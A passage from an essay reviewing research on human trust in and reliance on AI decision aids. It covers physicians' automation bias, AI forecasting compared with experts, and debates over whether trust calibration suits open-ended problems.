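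Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who knows nothing about an assistant's travel planning has some reason to consider how well it does other tasks. The sensible amount of carry-over depends on how strongly a system's abilities at different tasks are correlated, which participants had no way to know.

Within each task, participants revised their estimates about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. For example, someone whose estimate of 70% rests on the equivalent of ten past cases should lower it by about six points after an error, but would have lowered it by about three. This seems to conflict with the ship experiments, where the latest case had a large effect. But the benchmark may have been too high, because it came from participants' own predictions of how much one success or failure would change their estimate. Participants who overestimated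 that change would later seem to learn too slowly.

People let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves. This is the same pattern found in the pasteurisation plant more than thirty years earlier.

Experience can also mislead people about an aid that hasn't changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) used simple classifiers, not language models, that were right 80% of the time in every round. In one experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in photographs, and over three rounds they came to think it less accurate. In two others, 144 and 94 people checked whether a system had correctly labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and rated the words listed as reasons for each label, and they came to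 think the system more accurate. The success rate was the same in every experiment, so a delta rule based on that rate can't explain these opposite trends.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since the relevance of a word is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the presence of a face. But the tasks also differed in material and length, and only the text system listed reasons. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered trust in the photograph task, but in the tests reported in the article, it had no significant effect on trust in any of the three experiments. If reasons or subjective judgments do make people think an unchanged aid is improving, people are likely to make the same mistake with language models, because these give reasons with almost any answer.

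### Doctors who see a model's answer

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable to its errors. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and the group with flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Some of that gap may exist because good advice raised the other group's scores. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap came from automation bias.

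Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions, then showed them a language model's answer to each question with its cited sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% before the advice to 82.6% after it.

Physicians relied on the model much more when a source seemed to support its answer. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases with apparent support and 34% of cases without. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without. The researchers did not vary the support at random, so citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who finds a wrong answer persuasive may be more likely both to see support for it and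 to adopt it.

These physicians made more errors by relying on the model too little than by relying on it too much, although the paper's title warns of "false reliance". The published counts imply that the model was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so copying every answer would have beaten the 82.6% that the physicians achieved. In 171 decisions the model was right and the physician was initially wrong, and the physician failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them. In 48 decisions the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Even when no source seemed to support the model's answer, the model was right in 50 of the 75 decisions where only the model or only the physician was right.

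According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so results from written cases may not hold in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a physician could follow a few wrong suggestions without changing the notes enough for a classifier to detect.

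### Forecasts as good as an expert's

Even an expert may have little to correct in an AI forecast of a future event. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a comparison by the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

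Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Someone who picks a bot without knowing its record may therefore get a much weaker aid than the tie between the teams suggests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that some of the questions came from prediction markets and that forecasters received the market's current price. By August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. A user who has already looked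 at the market may therefore learn little from these AI systems' forecasts.

An expert who is as accurate as the AI should average the two forecasts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error by about 13%, but with a correlation of 0.9 the reduction is only 2.5%. Most users are not experts, and *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that language models were already better forecasters than the average member of the public by October 2025. A non-expert should usually give the AI's forecast most of the weight, unless they have relevant information that the AI lacks, such as an unannounced delay at the company where they work.

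### Relying on advice that the user cannot check

Doctors also find it hard to improve on a model's answers to written cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In two later trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes, access to a model helped physicians, but those with access still did not clearly outperform the model alone. Written cases favour the model because someone has already collected the facts that a doctor would have to get from the patient.

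Researchers disagree about what appropriate reliance requires of a user who can't improve on the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe it as adopting an AI's advice only when the advice is correct. In their view, a person who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even if this improves performance.

Their standard works well where users can check advice, because it measures whether the checking succeeds. Nobody can meet it for tomorrow's weather, since nobody knows in advance which forecasts will turn out right. By the standard of expected results, someone who does worse alone than a model does, and can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, relies on it appropriately by following all of them, including the wrong ones.

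Someone who uses a language model as a decision aid has to decide when to pay for an independent check, such as a second doctor's opinion. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $10,000, and a check would correct 80% of errors. The check is then worth up to $400 (0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000). If a mistake would cost only $100, the check is worth up to $4. To calculate this, the user has to estimate how often the model is wrong on similar questions, and can't get that estimate from the wording of the answer.

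### Is trust calibration still the right aim?

Trust calibration has traditionally aimed to supply that estimate, and some medical researchers still state its aim this way. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, describes the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the model's recommendations.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this aim suits only "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and their own goals. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker's real difficulty was deciding whether distance mattered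 most and whether to wait or turn back instead.

In "large-world" problems, people can't list all the options and outcomes. Benk and Sokol argue that these problems lack three things trust calibration needs: a way to judge whether the advice was correct, a stable standard of success, and a settled definition of the problem. For example, a conversation about changing careers may alter what a person wants from work, and therefore the standard for judging the advice. They add that people can also handle uncertainty without following an AI, by adopting a rule or proceeding in small steps. They object to researchers applying calibration to problems it doesn't suit, but don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

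Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. They argue that trust ratings can't replace such measures, because a person who trusts a system highly may follow it even when it is wrong. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so the review offers little evidence about experts. Its main point is compatible with the older theory, since Lee and See had already distinguished trust from reliance in 2004.

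Lee and See's call for specific trust also suggests a reply to Benk and Sokol. On this view, a language model has a separate capability for each kind of task and each version, defined as the chance that a new answer will be right. The hiker should trust the tool to compare distances, but not to choose a safe path. Biswas and colleagues similarly suggest that interfaces show users how reliable the system is in each domain.

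Specifying an aid's capability for each kind of task requires a lot of evidence. It takes about 120 outcomes to distinguish an aid that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. Fifty kinds of task would therefore require about 6,000 outcomes, which would have to be collected again for a new version. Individual users can't collect that many. Organisations that test models can, but their scores may overstate accuracy on new cases, as the dermatology results suggest.

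The reply also works only where someone can eventually score the advice. Guo and others give a more formal version of the older framework, defining reliance through statistical decision theory, but Benk and Sokol answer that it works only once someone has settled the decision problem. For a person considering a career in nursing, researchers could test how accurately a model states what nurses earn and how long the training takes. They could also survey people who changed careers about whether they were glad they did. But no track record can show whether this person would be happier as a nurse, or whether changing careers is the right question to ask, so trust has no measured capability to match on those points.
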